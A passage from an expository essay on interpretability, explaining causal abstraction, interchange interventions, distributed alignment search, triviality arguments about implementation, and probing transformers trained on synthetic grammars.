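| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The minus signs before 0.99 are essential. With plus signs, the last input would give y = 1.98, and the network would wrongly treat the two pairs as unalike even though the objects differ within both. For inputs of 0 and 1, the network would also work without k3 and k4. They are useful when objects can have other values, because two pairs may then differ by unequal amounts. If the differences are 0.9 and 0.4, k1 + k2 is 0.5, which would look like a mismatch, but subtracting 0.99 × 1.3 brings y back to 0.

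So far this only confirms that the network gives the right answers. To test whether B2 has the right causal role, we take (1, 0, 0, 0) as the base input and (0, 0, 0, 1) as the source. We run the network on the source, copy the values of h3 and h4, and put them into the run on the base:

```
base (1, 0, 0, 0):      h = 1, 0, 0, 0                         y = 0.01   C = 0
source (0, 0, 0, 1):    h = 0, 0, 0, 1                         y = 0.01   C = 0
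base after the swap:    h = 1, 0, 0, 1    k = 0, 0, 1, 1       y = 0      C = 1
```

In the circuit, B1 keeps its base value, 0, and B2 takes its source value, also 0. They are equal, so C = 1, as in the network. The output after the swap differs from the output on both the base and the source, so this test is more demanding than checking that a copied value reproduces its original output.

This operation, called an interchange intervention, sets part of a model to the value it would have had on a different input. There are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to choose a base and a source, but we don't need to try them all, because the k units depend only on the sums h1 + h2 and h3 + h4, and each sum is 0 or 1 on any input. The table covers three of the four combinations, and the fourth is the mirror image of the second row. The network therefore matches the circuit for every swap.

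The source contributed (0, 1) as the values of h3 and h4, while the input (1, 0, 1, 0) gives (1, 0). Both belong to the class "different", so B2 does not distinguish them. The first hidden layer records which object has the larger value, but the next layer uses only the sum, so the circuit leaves out a distinction that has no effect on the answer. If the network had a second output that depended on h3 alone, this grouping would not account for everything the network does.

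The values (1, 1) are equal, so the rule for B2 would count them as "same", but if we force them on the network, it behaves as if the second pair differed. No input produces them, because x3 − x4 and x4 − x3 cannot both be positive. The map must therefore leave (1, 1) undefined, as constructive abstraction permits. Interchange interventions avoid the problem because they use only values that some input produces, so they do not test how the network would behave in states that no input can reach.

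### Rotating before grouping

Training seldom produces a network as tidy as this one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the usual difficulty with a network that computes "and". Its output should be true only if both inputs are 1:

```
h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2
h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2
output: true if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8
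```

The network gives the right output for all four inputs. The high-level model has one variable for the first input, another for the second, and an output that is true if both variables are true. Suppose we match the first variable with h1, take (0, 1) as the base and copy h1 from the source (1, 1). Both variables in the high-level model are now true, so its output is true. In the network, h1 changes from −0.34 to 0.60, and h1 + h2 is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays false.

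Yet the network does keep the two inputs apart, in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. If we define

```
z1 =   0.94 h1 + 0.34 h2
z2 =  −0.34 h1 + 0.94 h2
```

then z1 equals x1 and z2 equals x2. The base has z = (0, 1). Copying z1 from the source gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the output is now true, as it should be.

A reversible change of variables like this is a translation. It loses no information, because we can recover h1 and h2 from z1 and z2. By Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition, a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. The translation re-describes the low-level variables, and the constructive abstraction then groups them.

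The definition depends on which translations are permitted. Geiger and colleagues give a second circuit for Premack's task. Gate D1 compares the first pair of inputs, gate D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2. Nothing depends on D1, so it is idle, like v in the first example. But we can define B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 if D1 = D2 and 0 otherwise. This translation is reversible, and it yields exactly the original circuit, in which B1 and B2 both affect C. However, to set B1 to 1, we have to fix D1 at 1 and also rewire D2 so that it compares only the second pair.

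Many people would deny that the second circuit implements the first. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that it does, because we can still use the translation to work out how to control the circuit, but they do not think every implementation is a good explanation. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if translations are unrestricted, nearly any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

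In practice, most researchers use linear translations, such as rotations. Some small networks are known to require non-linear ones. For example, recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length, and no rotation can separate the two. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear translation.

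### Counting the swaps that succeed

Exact abstraction is too much to expect of most trained networks. Researchers therefore usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the two models give the same output. For a set D of pairs, each with a base b and a source s,

```
IIA  =  (1 / |D|) × Σ [ L(b, with the swap from s) = H(b, with the swap from s) ]
```

where |D| is the number of pairs and the square brackets are worth 1 if the equation inside them holds and 0 if it doesn't.

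In the "and" network, with h1 matched to the first input and no rotation, the swap gives the wrong answer for only one of the 16 pairs, the one we tried. The IIA is therefore 15/16, or 94%, although the grouping is wrong. The high-level model's output is true for only four of the 16 pairs, so a device that always returned "false" would score 75%. An IIA means little unless we know roughly what an uninformative location would score.

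A single successful swap can also be misleading, because it may fit more than one hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues (2021) consider a network that adds three numbers, and the hypothesis that it adds the first two and then the third. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activity at the location thought to hold the first sum with its activity on (4, 5, 6), the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But if that location actually holds the sum of the last two numbers, the output would be 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. Copying from (4, 5, 7) instead would distinguish the two, giving 12 under the first hypothesis and 13 under the second.

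The choice of pairs is just as important for agreement. In a simple causal model of the running example, the first noun determines the subject's number, which determines the verb. Suppose a network wrongly makes the verb agree with the latest noun, and we copy the number it uses from one sentence to another. If neither sentence contains an attractor, the latest noun has the same number as the subject, so the network matches the causal model 100% of the time. With "The key to the cabinets" as the source, the causal model predicts "is" but the network produces "are". Because few ordinary sentences contain attractors, an average over them would hide the error.

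Like the direction that Schiffman found, this causal model fits both of the small grammars, so a perfect score would not favour either. To compare the grammars, we need a model with more variables, such as one for the phrase "the keys to the cabinet", and a task in which the value of that variable affects the result. A grammar alone is not such a model, because it specifies which structures are permissible, and somebody has to add which parts determine which others.

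*Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, treats IIA as one kind of approximate abstraction. Measuring approximate abstraction requires choosing how to score the match between the two models after an intervention, how to weight each intervention, and how to combine the scores into one number. IIA scores the match as all or nothing and takes the average. Other researchers have proposed using the worst case instead, and by that standard the unrotated "and" network fails outright. An average seems reasonable for roughly describing typical behaviour, but less so for deciding whether a network has a rule of agreement.

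### Learning the rotation

In the "and" network, we knew the angle. For a trained network, researchers have to find the rotation, and distributed alignment search (DAS), the method Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by gradient descent. Let h_b and h_s be the activation vectors for the base and the source at some layer. Let R be a table with k rows, each of length 1 and all at right angles, which picks out k directions in activation space. The swap replaces h_b with

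```
h_b  +  Rᵀ (R h_s − R h_b)
```

The formula replaces the base's components along those k directions with the source's and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Rᵀ turns the k numbers back into a full-length vector. In the "and" network, R is the single row (0.94, 0.34). R h_b is 0 and R h_s is 1, so the formula adds (0.94, 0.34) to (−0.34, 0.94) and gives (0.60, 1.28), as before.

DAS starts from an arbitrary R. It makes swaps for many pairs, compares the network's outputs with those of the high-level model, and adjusts R to reduce the difference. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of directions.

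Trained networks usually need the rotation because ordinary training does not reserve a unit for each variable. Gradient descent tends to produce overlapping codes, in which one unit contributes to several variables and one variable affects many units. The tensor product for "cabinet key" was such a code, and copying any two of its four numbers from another phrase would have corrupted both words. When the role vectors are orthogonal, unbinding the words is itself a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

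Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on networks that had learned Premack's task with objects represented by random vectors. The networks were perfectly accurate, even with new objects. For the hypothesis that a network compares each pair and then compares the results, the IIA in the first hidden layer was:

| How the variables were matched to the network | IIA |
|---|---|
| Learned rotation, best setting | 1.00 |
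| Learned rotation, worst setting | 0.88 |
| Whole units nearest to the learned rotation | 0.73 |
| Whole units, best found by brute-force search | 0.60 |

Anyone who looked only at whole units would have concluded that the network had no such intermediate steps. The best score in the second layer was 0.67, presumably because the network had already begun to combine the two comparisons.

Even with a perfect score, it can be unclear what a variable holds. The directions matched to "the first pair is the same" might store both objects, which the network compares later. Geiger and colleagues therefore searched within those directions for a smaller set that held the identity of the first object, but the IIA was about 0.51, no better than guessing. The network had evidently kept the relation and discarded the objects. A similar check on a language model had the opposite result. An apparent variable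 for whether one word entails another could be split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words.

The scores above are somewhat inflated because they come from the data used to learn the rotation and are the best of three attempts. Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance. It had no success with small networks, but the IIA rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the 16-number input. Apparently, a large enough space of random mechanisms contains some that a search can exploit. A high IIA is therefore better evidence when the rotation has few directions to choose from and also works on pairs that weren't used to learn it.

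Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits a 2023 study by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues with making the method practical for large language models. Their version also learns the number of directions. Finding the right site still takes a lot of computation, because researchers may have to fit a separate rotation at every candidate site. The method in *PLOT* (2026) is meant to reduce this computation by matching the effects of high-level variables with the effects of many sites at once.

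### Explaining more or explaining it faithfully

If 70% of swaps succeed, the high-level model may be mostly right, or it may be a poor description that often happens to give the right output. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) examined this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, using GPT-2 Small trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They considered seven high-level models. Three had a variable for a single number, three had one for the sum of two numbers, and the last had one for the total.

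Up to the fourth layer, the models with separate numbers fitted well. By the eleventh, only the total remained. In between, every model except the last was partly right. Among the two-number sums, the sum of the first two fitted best. This is probably because a transformer's attention can use the first number, but not the third, while it processes the second. The network seems to pass gradually from one stage to the next, and to be at different stages for different inputs.

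The model with the total was perfect at every layer because it has no internal structure that could be wrong. It requires only that some part of the network carry whatever determines the answer, and that the answer follow from it. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model and use it to measure how much a hypothesis explains. They divide the inputs among several high-level models and leave the remainder to the trivial one. The strength of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs that the trivial model does not cover, and its faithfulness is the IIA. One can nearly always increase faithfulness by assigning more inputs to the trivial model, which reduces strength.

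Combining models improved the trade-off between IIA and the share of inputs covered. On a second task, evaluating short logical expressions, no single model in one comparison could cover more than half the inputs at an IIA of 100%, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When Pîslar and colleagues lowered the required IIA to 80%, every model covered all the inputs, so the test could not distinguish between the hypotheses.

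Researchers risk choosing inputs to suit their hypothesis. Pîslar and colleagues group inputs according to which swaps succeed, and they count only swaps within a group. The inputs in a group might then have nothing in common except that swaps between them succeed. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, address this by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If the classifier succeeds, the groups reflect a real difference between inputs.

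Their simplest example is a version of GPT-2 Small trained to evaluate (p and q) or r, where each letter stands for a comparison that is true half the time. The formula (p or r) and (q or r) gives the same answers, so the two are related much as weakly equivalent grammars are. At one place in the seventh layer, Li and colleagues found directions that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. Nearly all swaps succeeded between inputs that had the same truth value for "p and q", but swaps between inputs that differed on it often failed.

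One would expect this pattern if the location held only r, because r determines the answer when "p and q" is false and has no effect on it when "p and q" is true. Such a location would have an IIA of 0.81 on random pairs, close to the 0.78 that Li and colleagues observed. The network therefore had a record of something other than the answer at that location, rather than a slightly unreliable record of the answer. Li and colleagues then added "p and q" to the high-level model as a separate variable and found a nearly perfect match for it elsewhere in the network. By repeating the procedure, they recovered the structure of the first formula, which they could not have distinguished from the second using the network's answers alone.

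## Whether realisation comes too cheaply

Every test described so far depends on somebody choosing a map from low-level states to high-level ones. If we allow enough maps, almost any system realises almost any grammar, so we learn very little about a particular brain or network from the claim that it realises one. Philosophers call such arguments triviality arguments.

### A cup of tea as an automaton

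In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary object realises every finite automaton. The argument assumes little more than that an object keeps changing and is never in exactly the same state twice. Take a cup of tea that is cooling down, and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B:

```
moment         1      2      3      4
tea            80°    76°    73°    71°
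automaton      A      B      A      B
```

We can let A stand for "80° or 73°" and B for "76° or 71°". The tea then goes from A to B, back to A and on to B, as the automaton does, and each of its states causes the next. To match a different automaton, we would only have to group the temperatures differently. We could even label them with four histories from the small grammar, "the", "the keys", "the keys to" and "the keys to the", and conclude that the tea has followed the beginning of the running example.

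These labels cover only what actually happened. If the second word had been "key", the automaton would have entered a different state, but the tea would still have cooled to 76°. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers therefore required an implementation to make the right transitions in every case that the automaton's rules cover, including cases that never arise. This is not quite enough, because an object with a clock and a dial can meet the condition for any automaton that takes no input. The dial records the starting state, the clock counts the steps since then, and we can group the combinations of readings into automaton states as we like.

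So Chalmers also required the states to have parts. One state might be the pair (PLURAL, BEFORE THE VERB). Each member must correspond to its own part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the rules specify. The tea has no part that we could switch from PLURAL to SINGULAR to change the verb and nothing else. Constructive abstraction makes much the same demands, and Geiger and colleagues note that people have generally assumed that such demands are sufficient.

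### A theorem about neural networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem returns once we allow every reversible translation of a network's layers. Under five conditions, any algorithm that solves a task passes every interchange intervention on any network that solves it:

- The possible inputs form a list that one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on, as finite texts do.
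- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation vector that would make the network give it.
- The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Language models can easily meet most of these conditions. Sutter and colleagues prove, for example, that a transformer with random weights meets the second condition with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision. Some models cannot produce every token in their vocabulary, which would violate the third condition, but such models seem to be rare.

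A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network has to choose the verb after four phrases. We can translate its activations into two coordinates, z1 and z2, that simply number the inputs:

```
                             z1   z2   verb
the key to the cabinet        1    1    is
the key to the cabinets       2    2    is
the keys to the cabinet       3    3    are
the keys to the cabinets      4    4    are
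```

Two algorithms can do this task. The direct one stores the number of the head noun and makes the verb agree with it. The roundabout one stores whether the two nouns match in number, then looks at the last noun. If the nouns match, it gives the verb the same number as the last noun, and otherwise the opposite number. Both always choose the right verb. For the direct algorithm, let z1 mean SINGULAR if it is 1 or 2, and PLURAL if it is 3 or 4. For the roundabout one, let z1 mean MATCH if it is 1 or 4, and MISMATCH if it is 2 or 3.

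Suppose we now take the first phrase as the base and copy z1 from the last phrase, which gives (4, 1). The direct algorithm predicts "are", because the stored number is now plural. The roundabout algorithm predicts "is", because it treats the nouns as matching and the base's last noun is singular. No input produces (4, 1), so we can choose which activation vector it translates back into. We pick an unused vector that makes the network answer "are" if we want to support the direct algorithm, or "is" if we want to support the roundabout one. Once we do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs, whichever algorithm we chose passes every swap.

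The general proof repeats this step at each layer. The inputs and swaps use only as many activation vectors as there are whole numbers. There are far more real numbers than that, so every vector can have its own value on every coordinate. A whole region of vectors also produces each answer, so an unused vector is always available. The spare coordinate, like z2 here, records the input for later layers.

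The translation in effect contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network contributes only its ability to tell inputs apart and to produce each answer when given a suitable vector. Geiger and colleagues suggest that one could read the proof as a recipe for controlling the network. But to follow it, we must first work out the algorithm's answer and then find a vector that produces it, and we could do both without knowing anything about how the network normally reaches its output.

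### What happens with learned translations

The theorem guarantees that a suitable translation exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks to serve as translations and tested them on new swaps. They began with Premack's task of comparing two pairs of objects, using a network with three layers of 16 units. One algorithm for this task compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. With linear translations, the IIA for this algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With non-linear translations, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network made the comparisons. Even when the network was untrained and could not do the task, the most complex translations reached an IIA of over 80%.

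They also used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet with non-linear translations, the algorithm matched models of all four sizes perfectly when their weights were still random. The theorem does not cover models that fail the task, so in this respect the problem is worse in practice than in theory. Linear translations gave a more believable result for the largest model, with IIA rising roughly in step with the model's accuracy and coming close to 100% only at the end of training.

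The most telling experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. Let a, b and c each stand for a comparison between two objects. The formulas "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always give the same answer, but they have different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the steps of the first formula in its second layer, and another to use those of the second. They then tested both formulas on both networks:

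| Formula the network was trained to use | Translation | IIA for (a and b) or (b and c) | IIA for b and (a or c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or (b and c) | linear | perfect | about 0.75 |
| (a and b) or (b and c) | non-linear | almost perfect | almost perfect |
| b and (a or c) | linear | about 0.65 | perfect |
| b and (a or c) | non-linear | perfect | perfect |

Linear translations identified the right formula each time, but non-linear ones could not distinguish between the formulas. A researcher who placed no restrictions on translations therefore could not expect to find out which of two weakly equivalent grammars a network realises.

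Some translations were too hard to learn. For the hypothesis that the network solves Premack's task by storing the first object itself, the IIA stayed around 50% even with non-linear translations. When Sutter and colleagues trained on only 1,000 swaps, the translation matched over 99% of those same swaps, which suggests that it lacked the capacity to store a table for more than a million. Geiger and colleagues stress that such translations are difficult to find, which is true for this hypothesis, but the other results show that a misleading translation can be easy to learn.

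### Grammars that differ only out of reach

Balcarras raises a related problem for human speakers, arguing that two claims common among followers of Chomsky cannot both be true. The first, the functionalist claim, is that to know a grammar tacitly is to stand in some relation to it that plays a certain causal role. Roughly, a speaker who stands in that relation to a grammar G and hears a sentence will, other things being equal, give it the meaning, structure and sound that G assigns. The relation is presumably that the speaker's brain implements G. The second claim is that the grammar a speaker knows determines which language the speaker has, and therefore what all its expressions mean.

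Let G be the correct grammar of someone's English, and let G′ be a grammar that matches G on every expression of fewer than 100,000 words but gives every longer definite description the meaning of "the cat". One such description might begin "the swan boat race trophy case lock key polish bottle lid" and continue with more nouns. Balcarras calls grammars like G′ "bent". Other bent grammars pair the sound of this description with the logical form of "and", so they also differ from G on structure and sound.

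We can now define a new relation, implementing\*, so that a brain implements\* G′ exactly when it implements G. This description of the brain is strange, but it picks out the same physical state, with the same causes and effects. Implementing\* also plays the required role. Because G and G′ agree on every expression of usable length, the speaker interprets all of these expressions as G′ requires.

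The speaker would not understand the enormous description as "the cat", as G′ requires, but would not understand it as G requires either. Nobody could parse a noun that is 300 trillion words long. Defenders of G attribute this to limits of memory and attention, which the phrase "other things being equal" is meant to cover, and a defender of G′ can do the same. If knowing a grammar requires exactly one relation to play the role, then nobody knows any grammar. If several relations may play it, every speaker knows G and a multitude of bent grammars. In that case, if a known grammar also determines the speaker's language, the enormous description means the same as "the cat" for all of us.

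One might say that the mechanism that interprets short descriptions would interpret long ones in the same way if it had more memory. Balcarras considers four ways to strengthen the functionalist account, some of which use facts like this about the mechanism.

**Competence.** Knowing G might always produce tacit knowledge of what each expression means, without exceptions for memory or attention. Balcarras replies that this tacit knowledge is another theoretical state defined by its role, so we can redefine it along with the relation to the grammar. Replacing tacit knowledge with ordinary knowledge would not help, because ordinary knowledge requires beliefs, and the systems that form beliefs have their own limits. Nobody can store infinitely many beliefs about meanings one by one, so these beliefs would have to follow from a finite set of axioms. A speaker would then also know any grammar with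 equivalent axioms, even one padded with billions of redundant ones.

We could require the brain to compute the grammar, in the sense that its causal structure matches the steps by which the grammar derives expressions. Balcarras answers that many grammars share the same derivational structure, since one can often replace items in the word list without changing that structure. Chalmers accepts that an object may implement several computations, but a follower of Chomsky wants a single grammar. Fixing the inputs and outputs, as Sutter and colleagues do, would exclude many of these replacements. It would not help with Balcarras's imaginary speaker Floyd, whose grammar gives descriptions of 100,000 words or more the meaning of "the cat". A grammar that gives them the meaning of "the mouse" has the same structure, so Floyd would count as knowing both grammars.

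Evans, Davies and Peacocke require mirroring. They would look for a state in Floyd that corresponds to the rule about cats, and would find none for the rule about mice. Balcarras replies by asking what makes a state carry the information that a description means "the cat". If the state's role does, we can redefine the role again. If the state must be a belief, the requirement is false, because a student may come to believe the axioms of English phonology in a class without believing everything that follows from them. The reply about roles seems weaker for a mechanism we can inspect, because it requires us to group Floyd's states so that the same state counts as "the cat" after a short description and "the mouse" after a long one. We can refuse such groupings, but then we need a principle for refusing them.

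**Naturalness.** Perhaps only the most natural of the grammars a speaker knows determines the language. Balcarras objects that Floyd would then have to speak ordinary English, whatever the evidence from Floyd's brain. There is also no accepted way to rank the naturalness of syntax and phonology. If we rank grammars by simplicity or elegance, the speaker's psychology no longer determines the language by itself. We could instead require the speaker's relation to the grammar to be the most natural one that plays the role. But implementing and implementing\* are each definable in terms of the other. Balcarras also argues that one can define a relation to a bent grammar in terms of brain chemistry, and that this relation may count as more natural than implementation because chemistry is more fundamental than computation.

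Balcarras does not settle whether to give up functionalism or the claim that a known grammar determines the speaker's language, but leans towards dropping the claim about grammar. This argument is less damaging to research on networks than the theorem is. The bent grammars match G on everything anyone could test, whereas the direct and roundabout algorithms imply different processes inside a network that reads a five-word phrase.

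### Which translations to exclude

The most common remedy is to permit only linear translations. A rotation of 16 activations has 120 adjustable angles, too few to hold a large lookup table. The experiment with the two formulas is good evidence that this restriction can work, but it may still be too loose. Sutter and colleagues found that linear translations sometimes had a higher IIA than the language model's own accuracy, so the rotation may have supplied part of the answer. They also cite Makelov and colleagues (2024), who found that replacing activations along a direction can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway. Other researchers have replied that such cases may be artefacts of particular evaluation methods.

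The restriction can also exclude real mechanisms. The earlier recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences have what Csordás and colleagues (2024) call onion representations. No rotation can separate a symbol from its position in these representations, and if a symbol occurs twice, the network stores both occurrences along the same line. A researcher limited to rotations might conclude that these networks do not track symbols and positions separately, although they repeat the sequences. In other cases, researchers may have chosen the wrong high-level variables. A transformer trained on Othello seemed to represent the board non-linearly when researchers looked for black and white pieces. Others later found a linear representation by looking for the current player's pieces and the opponent's.

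Requiring states to be natural would exclude the lookup table and the strange grouping of Floyd's states, but it is hard to say what is natural without relying on habit. The tensor product for "cabinet key" looks like an arbitrary mixture to somebody who thinks in terms of single units, yet it may be exactly what a network uses. Geiger and colleagues add that causal explanation, understood as a guide to controlling a system, provides no reason to prefer natural states.

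Some philosophers would first settle what the internal states represent, and accept only translations consistent with that. Geiger and colleagues use three criteria from earlier work by Jacqueline Harding. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. The first criterion excludes very little here, because under the theorem's conditions every layer carries all the information about the input. Interchange interventions were supposed to test the second. The third is more useful, but it requires a judgement about which algorithm to attribute to the system. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly. We can say that the network made a mistake only if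 we attribute the simpler algorithm to it. Somebody who says that a model has the agreement rule but misapplies it after an attractor makes the same choice.

A preference for simplicity would support that choice, and it would exclude most lookup tables if we count the complexity of the translation as well as that of the algorithm. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a property instead of finding it in the network. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or how long a description it needs, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled how to balance simplicity against accuracy. A preference for simplicity can also lead us to the wrong mechanism. Balcarras gives the example of minimalist grammars, a type developed from Chomsky's later work. Each has a strongly equivalent grammar of another type whose rules may be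 exponentially larger, and a speaker's brain could turn out to use the larger grammar.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues do not count every implementation as a good explanation. They propose to judge mappings by what they help us predict. Suppose a child can do Premack's task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the results. If the child can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. If the child fails, the state we took to represent sameness represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

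Geiger and colleagues cite evidence from language models that locating causal variables with linear translations can help in this way. Huang and colleagues (2025) used the method to predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. One task is to determine whether a price lies between two numbers, and the new version might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The models tended to succeed when they had matched the new input to the procedure they already used.

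The criterion also identifies some of the misleading translations. In the main experiment with names, Sutter and colleagues used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names could appear in both. When they used separate sets of names, even complex translations no longer worked for the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. For the trained model, non-linear translations remained perfect and linear ones did reasonably well. For agreement, a comparable test would be to learn the translation on phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet" and try it on relative clauses with different nouns.

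Good predictions about new inputs still do not guarantee the right algorithm. In the experiment with the two formulas, the non-linear translations also worked on swaps unseen in training. The formulas give the same answer for every input, so the network's ordinary behaviour on new inputs could not distinguish them. They differ only in what should happen after a swap, and that depends on the translation.

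The criterion could also be too strict if it required the network itself to handle new inputs. A speaker who had memorised Evans's hundred sentences one by one would fail on a new name, but the list would still be the correct description of that speaker. The criterion should instead require our predictions, including predictions of failure, to be accurate for new cases.

A successful mapping may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined whether a network's explanation is identifiable, meaning that the evidence leaves just one candidate. According to Sutter and colleagues, the paper shows that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different subspaces of it. The second finding may be harmless, since a network might store the subject's number in two places and use both. The first is more serious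 for anyone who wants to say which grammar a network realises. If two grammars match the network, we need an intervention for which they predict different results, and a reason for choosing the translation that doesn't depend on which grammar we hope to find.

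## Transformers trained on grammars that are known in advance

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by writing a grammar themselves, generating strings from it and training a transformer on the strings alone. They then know the correct tree for every string and can compare it with what a probe finds. They can also generate test strings on which two rival rules disagree, even if such strings are rare in ordinary text. They still don't know which rules the network has learned, because it could produce the right strings using a weakly equivalent grammar or no grammar at all.

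### Strings that are hard to parse

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, designed context-free grammars for this purpose. In a context-free grammar, each rule replaces a single symbol regardless of its neighbours, as in both small grammars of keys and cabinets. Allen-Zhu and Li's main grammars have seven levels, with one symbol at the top and three at every level below. The symbols at the lowest level are the digits 1, 2 and 3, which serve as words. Every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, so six rounds of replacement can produce up to 3⁶ = 729 digits. Strings from the hardest grammar are typically about 250 digits long. That grammar probably generates more than 10⁸⁰ different strings, yet a random series of digits has almost no chance of being one of them.

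Here are some of its rules, with letters in place of Allen-Zhu and Li's numbers for the higher symbols:

```
B → 1 2        B → 3 1 1      B → 3 3 1
C → 1 1        C → 3 3        C → 1 2 1
P → C B        Q → B B
```

By these rules, 3 3 1 2 is a P, consisting of 3 3 and 1 2. If we insert another 1, we get 3 3 1 1 2, which is a Q consisting of 3 3 1 and 1 2. So whether the third digit belongs with the first two depends on what comes later.

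The standard way to parse such strings is dynamic programming, which solves small problems first, stores the answers and combines them. Let DP(i, j, a) be 1 if the digits after position i, up to and including position j, can come from the symbol a. For a rule with two symbols on the right,

```
DP(i, j, a) = 1   if there is a rule a → b c and a position k
                  with DP(i, k, b) = 1 and DP(k, j, c) = 1
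```

For 3 3 1 1 2, the stored answers are:

```
i to j     digits         symbol
0 to 2     3 3            C
0 to 3     3 3 1          B
1 to 4       3 1 1        B
2 to 4         1 1        C
3 to 5           1 2      B
0 to 5     3 3 1 1 2      Q, from B (0 to 3) and B (3 to 5)
```

The first five entries come from comparing short stretches of the string with the rules. Two of them combine to cover the whole string, and the other three are not part of any complete parse. Since the method parses each stretch only once, the work grows roughly with the cube of the string's length, even when the number of possible trees grows much faster.

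### Reading the tree from the activations

Allen-Zhu and Li trained transformers about the size of GPT-2 Small on 4.9 billion digits. They then gave the models the first 50 digits of new strings to complete. Most of the best models' completions followed the grammar, although one wrong digit was enough to make a string ungrammatical.

To find out whether the models had recovered the trees, the researchers trained probes to predict the symbol above each digit at every level. The probes were linear but could combine vectors from the whole string, because the symbol above an early digit may depend on later ones. For the hardest grammar, they were correct this often (in per cent):

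| Levels above the digits | Transformer with relative positions | Transformer with fixed attention | DeBERTa | Untrained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 2 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| 3 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| 4 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| 5 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

DeBERTa learns by filling in missing words instead of predicting the next one. It did worse on the highest levels, perhaps because the nearby digits are usually enough to fill a gap.

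At the last digit of a phrase, the probe needed only the vectors at that position and its immediate neighbours. The networks therefore hold a phrase's symbol where the phrase ends, which is also the earliest point at which a parser could identify it.

To form the Q in the example, a parser must combine a B that ends at position 3 with a B that ends at position 5. If the network stores each B where it ends, position 5 has to attend to position 3. Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention at each distance and found that the remaining attention tended to link the end of one phrase to the end of an adjacent phrase, as in this example. Choosing the next digit also requires calculating which symbols can follow the string so far, and this calculation too needs links between the ends of adjacent phrases.

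Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the models largely mimic dynamic programming. They don't claim to have found a particular program, since the dynamic programming table can be filled in exponentially many orders. The results in the fixed-attention column weaken even this conclusion. In that model, each attention head averages over a set number of preceding positions, whatever digits they contain, so it cannot attend selectively to the ends of phrases. Yet the probes recovered the tree from it just as well. It also matched the hardest grammar's next-digit probabilities better than the original GPT-2 design did, with an average divergence of 0.0011 against 0.0046, where 0 is a perfect match. The model with relative positions did better still, at 0.0004, so attention to phrase ends may well help, but a transformer can learn most of this grammar without it.

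Allen-Zhu and Li also did not overwrite a stored symbol to see whether the continuation changed. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, tried a similar intervention with a much simpler language, whose strings mix several types of bracket that must each balance separately. Singh trained probes to count the unclosed brackets of each type, then removed a probe's main direction from the final vectors of a one-layer transformer. The share of strings with every prediction correct fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions made no difference. The output step evidently uses the count. But Singh did not rerun the network on the altered vectors, so the experiment can't show whether the network uses one count to work out the next.

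### What a transformer can represent

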